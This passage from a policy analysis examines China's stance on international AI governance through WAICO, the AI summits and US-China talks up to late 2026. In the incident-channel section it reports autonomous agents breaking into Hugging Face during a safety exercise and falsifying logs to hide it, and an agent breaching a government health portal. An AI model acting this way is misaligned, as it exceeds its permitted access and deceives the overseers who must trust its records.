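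In 2023 nobody offered China a binding limit on frontier AI, so none of this shows that it would have refused one. The Initiative shows what Beijing wanted when it chose the terms itself, which is much weaker evidence than a refusal would be.

### The Action Plan and the UN Dialogue

China followed its resolution with a capacity-building plan in September 2024 and then with the broader *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The Action Plan came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. The American lead had probably shrunk since the Initiative, so if the parity hypothesis is right, the Action Plan should show China somewhat more willing to discuss real constraints.

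Most of the plan is about developing AI faster. China calls for "bold experimentation", more data centres and computing power, better data and fewer technology barriers. Only one of the thirteen points is mainly about safety. In it, China repeats its earlier requests for risk testing and tiered management. It also asks governments to share information about AI threats, develop ways of responding to emergencies, and explore systems for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. In the point on capacity-building, China also suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments.

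These measures could be valuable in an accident, but they would hardly slow anyone's research. Mutual recognition might even save developers time, because they would not have to repeat tests in every market. The plan otherwise contains less restraint than the Initiative. China still asks for AI to be controllable but no longer says that it must always remain under human control, and the plan does not mention military uses. The Initiative's attack on coercive measures is also missing, perhaps because China wanted other governments to support the plan. Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to its adoption.

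China's position on openness has changed slightly. In 2023 it asked, without qualification, for AI technologies to be available on open-source terms. In 2025 it asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that in 2026 Chinese agencies were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of the companies' models, the learned numbers needed to run them.

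If Beijing did restrict downloads, it would be withholding technology much as the Initiative had asked others not to. That would be good evidence that China would write the clause differently if it were ahead in AI. So far, though, the evidence is a report of discussions, and China also has commercial reasons to stay open. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argues that China wants open-weight models to become the global default and so undercut American companies that charge for closed ones. According to Chatham House, Alibaba's Qwen models have almost a billion downloads. Chinese developers mainly stood to gain access to foreign models when China first asked for openness, but by 2026 they also stood to gain customers.

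At the United Nations, China has supported both the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created alongside it. In the Action Plan, it asked for both to start work early. Yao reports that the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Beijing's support seems consistent and may well be sincere, but it does not require China to accept any restraint. The panel provides scientific assessments and governments use the Dialogue to exchange views, but neither body can order a developer to stop.

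Xi returned to human control in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, calling for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (*Full text*, 2026, Xinhua's transcript). The language on risk is more detailed than in 2023, and a government that took it seriously could base real constraints on it. But Xi did not say what monitoring should look for, or what would happen if it revealed a danger. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose the "overstretching" of national security. Nearly three years after the Initiative, China had still not proposed a binding limit on its own developers.

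### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most substantial proposal has been a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed on the day the Action Plan appeared. Ma said China wanted WAICO to match supply with demand in AI, help developing countries build their capacity, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. He also spoke of using China's "first mover advantage", and especially Shanghai's. He was referring to AI cooperation and perhaps industrial applications, but the phrase suggests that China's government does not see itself only as a follower.

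*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. By mid-August the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, put the number of founding states at 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union had signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

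The agreement gives the organisation very little power to restrain anyone. *Интеллектуальное большинство*, Sytnik's article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarises its terms. Each member has one vote on a council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. China has no formal veto, so other members could in principle outvote it. But the organisation deals only with civilian AI, members settle disputes through consultation, and nobody can force them into arbitration. It also has no permanent body of independent technical experts, who would be essential for checking compliance with a limit on training or capabilities.

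WAICO's planned work has little to do with limits on AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities: capacity-building, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and 30 countries are to get access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

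Outside experts disagree about what China gets in return. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European think tank, thinks WAICO mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may build a steady group of supporters for Beijing's positions at the United Nations and open markets for Chinese AI. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make China's state-centred approach to the internet and AI seem normal, as officials train together and agree on standards. Sytnik suggests that WAICO could become a bargaining chip in China's dealings with the United States.

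A country's position in AI does not fully explain whether it joined. Seven of the eleven BRICS countries signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. India also trails in frontier AI, and it wants to speak for the Global South itself. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then signed the WAICO agreement in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. Issuing that warning would give Beijing a new example of the "exclusive groups" it complained about in 2023.

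WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China had been the first to ratify it (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government then accepted it too, Vesti.ru reported on 18 November. It is unclear when the agreement takes effect. Klerk.ru gives 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

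At the organisation's first summit in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, Tehran Times reports. An Iranian diplomat also called there for action against the military use of AI, which lies outside the organisation's remit. Even if the members wanted to limit frontier AI, their organisation would be poorly suited to doing so, because China is the only member with developers near the frontier. A cap that they all obeyed would slow Chinese developers but not American ones, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it.

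## The Bletchley Declaration and the later AI summits

On 1 November 2023, two weeks after releasing its own Global AI Governance Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The summit at Bletchley Park in England was the first in a series of international AI summits that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. We can use the series to compare how the Chinese and US governments responded to the same documents, although the hosts didn't always invite both to the same meetings.

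### What the Declaration required

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned the problem of controlling AI that does not follow human intentions. By signing, China accepted that the technology in which it was trying to catch up might be very dangerous.

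The signatories were much vaguer about what to do. They agreed to study the risks together, but each government would write its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. It gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Declaration calls on developers to submit frontier models for testing. That overstates it, since the signatories didn't name anyone to receive the models or say what should happen after a bad result.

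The Declaration set no limits on capabilities or compute and made no provision for inspectors, so laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco could carry on as before. According to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), executives and policymakers who had hoped for concrete action were disappointed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from an organisation that sent its chief executive to the summit, reads China's signature as a sign that it wants to engage with other countries on AI. That is probably right, but a government that wants to talk about AI risks may still be unwilling to accept limits.

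The Declaration contains none of the stricter, binding limits that prominent Chinese scientists supported. Concordia AI also reports on a meeting in England that autumn between Chinese and Western scientists, which the Tsinghua University researchers Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang helped to convene. The scientists wanted governments to require registration and outside safety audits for models above a certain level of capability, to agree on red lines, and to shut down any system that crossed them.

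### Equal rights and testing

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. He said that countries of every size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. This statement comes closest, of those Chinese officials made at Bletchley, to the reasoning behind the parity hypothesis. A country that claims an equal right to develop AI can object to any limit that would leave it permanently behind. The claim also clearly bore on export controls, because the new American rules of October covered the H800 and A800, two Nvidia chips that many Chinese developers relied on.

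But RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that Wu also asked for restraint, repeating the Initiative's requests for risk-based testing and human control. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation wanted an international mechanism open to every country.

China was also working on its own tests. Three weeks before the summit, a Chinese standards committee had published a draft standard for the security reviews that companies must complete before registering a generative AI service. According to Concordia AI, reviewers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent would have to pass. They would also put 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers would have to pass. Separate rules, due to take effect that December, required outside experts to review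 some highly autonomous systems before development began.

The draft standard dealt more with political content, discrimination and privacy than with catastrophic risks. Still, such reviews take time, and the government was preparing to impose them on developers who were well behind their American competitors. So a trailing power may accept some measures that slow it down. The parity hypothesis is easier to defend as a claim about international limits, since Beijing can relax its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

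### The agreement China was not offered

On 2 November Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together to test new models before release. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he called this a landmark agreement. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants: the European Union, ten countries (including the United States and Britain) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). The list does not include China or any Chinese company, although Alibaba and Tencent had sent people to the summit.

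China did not turn this agreement down. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives did not take part in the second day's talks, and that a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing. Sunak defended including China in only part of the programme, saying that British policy was to engage with Beijing where it could but also to protect against risks. He added that Britain had achieved its aim of getting China to attend and sign the Declaration.

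Britain seems to have chosen the participants for their political alignment more than for their position in AI. Eighteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the testing statement, among them India, Brazil, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Italy and Australia took part, although no Italian or Australian company did. VOA reports that British officials described the group as countries "with shared values". China's absence is therefore weak evidence of what a trailing power would refuse.

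Accounts differ on whether Wu took part on Thursday, 2 November. VOA says that China did not participate, but The Japan Times (2023) reports that Wu's ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Britain had not listed him among the like-minded participants, and he did not appear in the group photograph. The accounts may both be right, because the day included other meetings. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions a set of roundtables, one of them led by the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden. Even if Wu attended one of these, the British government did not count China among the participants in the testing plan. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI, and Sunak said each had promised to nominate experts.

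Judging by the wording, China would have had to do rather little if Britain had invited it. The governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that someone other than the developer evaluated frontier models. Each would deal with the models developed in its own country, under its own laws. They planned to invest in testing, work towards common methods and share results where it was safe. They did not promise to block the release of models that failed. On those terms, Beijing would have overseen the testing of Chinese models, much as it was already preparing to do, and the testing would probably have delayed them only slightly.

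A government worried only about catching up would have had little reason to refuse, but China might have had other concerns. The tests were to cover national security risks, and the governments planned to explore lending each other staff. Chinese officials might not have wanted Americans to learn how well Chinese models could help with hacking or weapons. Sunak's remark about protecting against risks suggests that Western governments had a similar worry about China. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it could keep two countries from testing models together even if neither was ahead.

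### Seoul and the safety institutes

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul and online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. They again divided the programme between a small group and a larger one. On the first day, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day.

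China attended the ministers' meeting in person but did not sign its statement, which is the closest it came to a refusal at any of the summits. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories. It says that China took part in the safety discussions but does not explain why China did not sign. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, also reports that China joined the talks but did not sign.

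The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from "The World and Japan" Database, they planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. A model might cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

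China's choices seem at first to fit the parity hypothesis. It signed a vague text in 2023 and stayed out of a more demanding one in May 2024, when its lag in AI was at or near its widest. A Chinese official could have feared that Western governments would choose thresholds to suit their own companies and later turn those thresholds into limits.

But the ministers had not yet agreed on any thresholds, or on stopping a model that crossed one. If governments had gone on to enforce thresholds, these might have set a limit above the level of both countries' current models, which would favour the follower. The parity hypothesis therefore gives China no clear reason to stay out.

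The way the hosts organised the summit may better explain why China did not sign in Seoul. The ministers said they were acting on priorities from the first day, when the leaders had met without China. They also planned to share testing methods and data through AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and China did not have one. Beijing is less likely to have objected to the references to human rights, since the Bletchley Declaration contains them too. Some absences may have had ordinary causes. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but did not in Seoul.

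Chinese industry was less cautious than the government. The day before, 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including companies from China, according to the British government. The signatories voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said the commitments set thresholds of risk beyond which companies would not release a model. These promises went further than the ministers' statement, and Beijing evidently did not prevent Chinese companies from making them.

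The safety institutes began to form a network at the same summit. Britain and the United States had announced their institutes at Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs by May 2024. The European Union planned to use its AI Office for the same purpose. Ten countries and the Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate, and China was not among them. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, planned to bring the members together in San Francisco later that year.

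This network mattered more than the declarations because its members would test models and could learn from each other's methods. It is also another reason to interpret China's record carefully, since a government outside the group developing the tests had little influence over their design and could reasonably hesitate to endorse thresholds that would depend on them.

### Paris and New Delhi

China and the United States switched positions at the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. China was one of 61 signatories of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, while the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). The signatories gave priority to making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet,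 which did not require any of them to slow AI development.

China also sent a more senior representative to Paris than the vice minister who had attended Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went as Xi's special envoy, although Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the government delegation as quite low-key. Several Chinese research institutions used the summit to launch the China AI Safety & Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says they presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The same newsletter notes that shortly before the summit, one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

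The timing is consistent with the parity hypothesis. China took part at a higher level, sending a vice premier, and founded an association that could talk to foreign safety institutes just as its developers seemed to be catching up. But neither step required China to accept any limit. France may also have made it easier for China to take part by giving safety less prominence. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics.

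The American refusal had little to do with protecting a lead, since the statement would not have reduced it. Nine months earlier, the United States had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which the ministers said that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably and help to close digital divides. That weakens the argument that a leader dislikes promises of "open" and "inclusive" AI because they imply sharing. The United States was ahead on both occasions, but Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between.

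The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation of AI in his Paris speech. He also accused authoritarian governments of using the technology to control their citizens and of subsidising cheap exports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China opposed drawing ideological lines. Britain, which was not the leader in AI, gave different reasons for refusing to sign the summit's statement. It said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

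India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit can't count as evidence for or against the parity hypothesis without a confirmed list of signatories. Even with a list, a signature by either government would be weak evidence unless the text required more than the Paris text did.

### Does the gap explain who signed?

The table sets China's record beside Washington's for the documents from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.

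| Date | Document | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Statement on testing | Not among the participants | Took part |
| 2 November 2023 | Plan for a scientific report | Agreed | Agreed |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Not invited to the leaders' session | Signed |
| 21 May 2024 | Statement of intent on safety institutes | Outside the group | Signed |
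| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | Attended, did not sign |

Counting signatures alone makes China look less cooperative than it was, because three of the four agreements it did not sign were among a group that Western governments had put together without it. Seoul was the only case in which China joined the discussions and then did not sign. The United States did the same in Paris.

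China was behind the United States at all three summits, yet it signed at Bletchley and Paris but not in Seoul. The United States signed the first two texts and refused the third, although it was ahead each time. Relative position therefore cannot by itself explain either country's choices. Most of the countries that signed in Seoul were further behind than China. Perhaps they could sign easily because few of them had developers whom a threshold might one day restrict. China did have such developers, and they had a realistic chance of catching up.

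The size of the gap fits China's signing record better than the existence of a gap does. China signed at Bletchley while the gap was still growing, did not sign at Seoul when it was about its widest, and signed again at Paris after it had probably narrowed. But the Seoul statement was also the most specific of the three, so a government that preferred vague commitments would have left the same record, whatever its position in AI.

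To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have had to offer China the Seoul terms again after it had narrowed the gap. The Paris summit was the obvious occasion, because the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds ready by then. But the Paris statement set no thresholds, so Beijing did not have to decide whether it would now accept them.

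## Government talks with Washington from Geneva in 2024 to the dialogue of 2026

At the summits, China responded to texts that other governments had drafted. In talks with the United States alone, it could ask for something in return, and it wanted relief from export controls. The two governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold another until September 2026, in New York. They scheduled a further round for 27 November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

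### Two accounts of Geneva

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva meeting at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. American officials expected little from it. Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* reports that they ruled out deal-making and a joint statement. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, one official hoped to explore whether all countries could accept some common rules, although Washington and Beijing were also competing to shape them. The Biden administration was meanwhile planning to shield American proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from China and Russia. The Chinese delegation therefore had reason to expect more restrictions whatever it said in Geneva.

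The two governments agree on who attended the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) names their Chinese counterpart as Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

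After the Geneva meeting, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the United States had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and had raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC", but it did not mention chips. The Chinese foreign ministry, in a readout translated by Geopolitechs, said that China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in AI governance and had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The readout did not mention misuse.

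The Chinese ministry added that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI and would keep working on what Biden and Xi had agreed. Neither government announced a second meeting or reported any proposal for a limit. American officials had ruled out a deal beforehand, so they almost certainly did not propose a binding limit that China could have refused.

### Experts, diplomats and chips

McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to the meeting and they set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. He led American AI policy towards China under Biden, so he was well placed to know what happened. But he also has a stake in how people judge that policy, and he uses the episode to argue for tighter controls.

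Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He says the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. He doesn't name a source, so his account may come from the same circle of American officials and should not count as independent confirmation.

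The list of participants makes the contrast look less sharp. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, which all deal with AI, sent people to Geneva. But the list names agencies, not individuals, so we cannot tell how much their representatives knew about frontier models. The Chinese readout confirms that a diplomat led the delegation and that China protested about restrictions. It also says that both sides presented their views on AI's risks and the steps they had taken to manage them, a point McGuire leaves out.

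Neither government seems to have explained publicly why no second round followed. Singer thinks the two sides had expected different conversations. He also writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures, was rejected in 2024. He does not say who proposed it or how far it got. Washington presumably rejected it, since only Washington could have eased the controls.

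Other disputes may have contributed. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. When Trump took office in January 2025, the officials who had led the American delegation were no longer in charge. Any of these reasons could have ended the talks even if China had been at parity with the United States.

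### What linkage can tell us

If China makes safety commitments conditional on chips, it is practising linkage, as Kosygin did when he told Johnson that Vietnam had to come before arms talks. The parity hypothesis easily explains this. A trailing power that cares most about catching up loses little by asking for chips first. If the leading power agrees, the trailing power catches up sooner, and if the leading power refuses, the trailing power avoids discussing limits without having to reject any. McGuire likewise thinks Beijing sees safety dialogues as an opportunity to get more of the technology it needs to catch up.

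But an ordinary bargainer would behave the same way. Washington wanted Chinese cooperation on safety and Beijing wanted chips, so it made sense for Beijing to ask for chips in return. A government can do this from any position, as long as the other side wants something from it.

If the United States gave China access to chips, China should make the safety commitments in return if it is bargaining, but would still refuse if it puts parity first. Lower tariffs could also satisfy China if it is bargaining, but they would do little to close the gap in AI. The American government made no such concession in Geneva, so the meeting doesn't show which explanation is right.

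Beijing may also not have linked safety talks to chips at all. The Chinese foreign ministry reported a protest, which is weaker than a condition. Governments often raise a standing grievance at a meeting on another subject so that nobody can later say they dropped it. Showing that Beijing made safety talks conditional on chips would require evidence that it refused to discuss safety after Washington turned down its demand.

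### The return to talks in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. By then both sides had new reasons to discuss AI risks. Singer noted on the eve of the summit that frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. Chinese researchers were also taking extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

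The summit seems to have produced little on AI beyond an opening for more talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels uncertain.

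In September, shortly before Xi's visit, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of their trade consultations, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In effect, the two governments had started again in a new forum instead of reviving the Geneva one.

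Both sides described the New York meeting warmly. Bessent called it "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese officials had also called the Geneva talks in-depth and constructive, so the wording is not a sign of progress.

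The two governments gave the AI dialogue to the officials who were also negotiating tariffs and investment, although McGuire had advised Washington to limit any such dialogue to safety and leave export controls out of it. This made it easier for either side to offer a concession on trade in return for one on AI. The governments may also have chosen these officials for convenience, because Bessent and He already met regularly and had direct access to their leaders.

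### The September agreement

At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi approved a standing dialogue on AI and an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The White House published its version of the arrangements late on Friday 25 September, and Chinese state media carried the Chinese version the next day.

The two texts agree on nearly everything of substance. In Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round is due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the same purpose and deadline from the American fact sheet. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that the two sides had agreed to use it.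 The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" throughout, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Trump administration uses the two terms interchangeably, so the choice of term probably doesn't affect what the dialogue covers.

Both versions left more important questions open. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. McGuire said at a panel discussion covered by VOA that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

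### What an incident channel would need

Two accidents earlier in 2026 suggest a use for the channel. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might well mistake the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not attacked deliberately.

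A phone line alone would not solve this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably also need technical staff who could judge a report quickly.

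Experts differ on which incidents they have in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes both deliberate attacks and research accidents, and thinks that anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. A government has much more interest in reporting an accident that the other side could mistake for an attack than in reporting an attack it ordered.

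The channel would barely slow Chinese developers. They would have to report accidents, which takes staff and might embarrass them, but they could keep training models as before. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to reveal what the model can do and how its developer tried to contain it. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two governments protect such information. This is a small-scale example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

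China may gain more from the channel than the United States does. Both accidents that VOA describes involved American systems, and as long as American models are more capable, many of the most serious incidents are likely to come from them. China therefore has good reason to want early warning from the United States.

### What China wanted to discuss next

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian on what the November round might cover, gives more detail than either government did. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

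The post suggests that the two governments first define what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then write rules for the incident channel, covering which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The post also calls for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for other countries to be heard, a theme of the Global AI Governance Initiative.

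Agreed definitions would not slow anyone by themselves, but no government could write a serious limit without them. Two countries could hardly agree on when developers should slow or halt a training run if they disagreed about which results were dangerous. A trailing power that feared limits might therefore prefer to keep the definitions vague. China's state media were instead asking for precise definitions, and for consequences when a government broke the reporting rules, which goes further than anything in the Initiative. This is weak evidence against the parity hypothesis, however, because a state-media post is not a negotiating position and accepting a definition does not commit a country to any limit.

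The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on the American side, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Singer had proposed something similar in May, suggesting that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They should not share specialised biological knowledge that could make models more dangerous, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. China would give up nothing in such an exchange and might learn something useful.

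A rule about testing would be more demanding. In a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties, if strict, could delay releases. But China already has its own reviews, so it may object less to the delay than to giving the United States a say in those reviews.

Washington was not offering such a rule, though. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so Chinese negotiators did not have to reveal how they would respond to a binding offer.

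### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling. American officials were now trying to close off both routes, though how much compute China loses will depend on enforcement.

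Beijing did not break off safety talks in response to the rules, which suggests that it had not made them strictly conditional on chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry said that the rules violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But when Xi met Trump on 19 November, he called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

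The meeting lasted about an hour, and AI was one of many subjects, along with Iran and farm exports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who was in the city for the summit, who thought it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI or export controls.

China's response remained mild in the following week. On 24 November its commerce ministry extended the suspension of Chinese export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, though it could have retaliated quietly by letting the suspension lapse. The Straits Times attributes this restraint mainly to China's wish to see how Washington would enforce the rules and to Xi's interest in calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. However, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that on 1 December the ministry accused Washington of using the restrictions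 on chips and overseas compute to suppress China's AI development.

So China protested against the rules without publicly making AI talks depend on their withdrawal. This suggests that any linkage was looser in 2026 than McGuire's account of Geneva implies, though the case for linkage would be much stronger if China cancelled the November round because of the chip rule. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the date of 27 November and were preparing the meeting through the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November. If the meeting went ahead, Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks within two weeks of a serious new restriction.

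### Would any of it slow China?

The table sorts what the two governments agreed or discussed in 2026, with the chip rule for comparison.

| Item | Status | Effect on Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | None |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, details open | Very small; they may have to report accidents |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | None, or some benefit |
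| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | None on general-purpose models |
| Shared definitions of risk | Suggested by Chinese state media | None until a rule refers to them |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Imposed by Washington | Potentially large |

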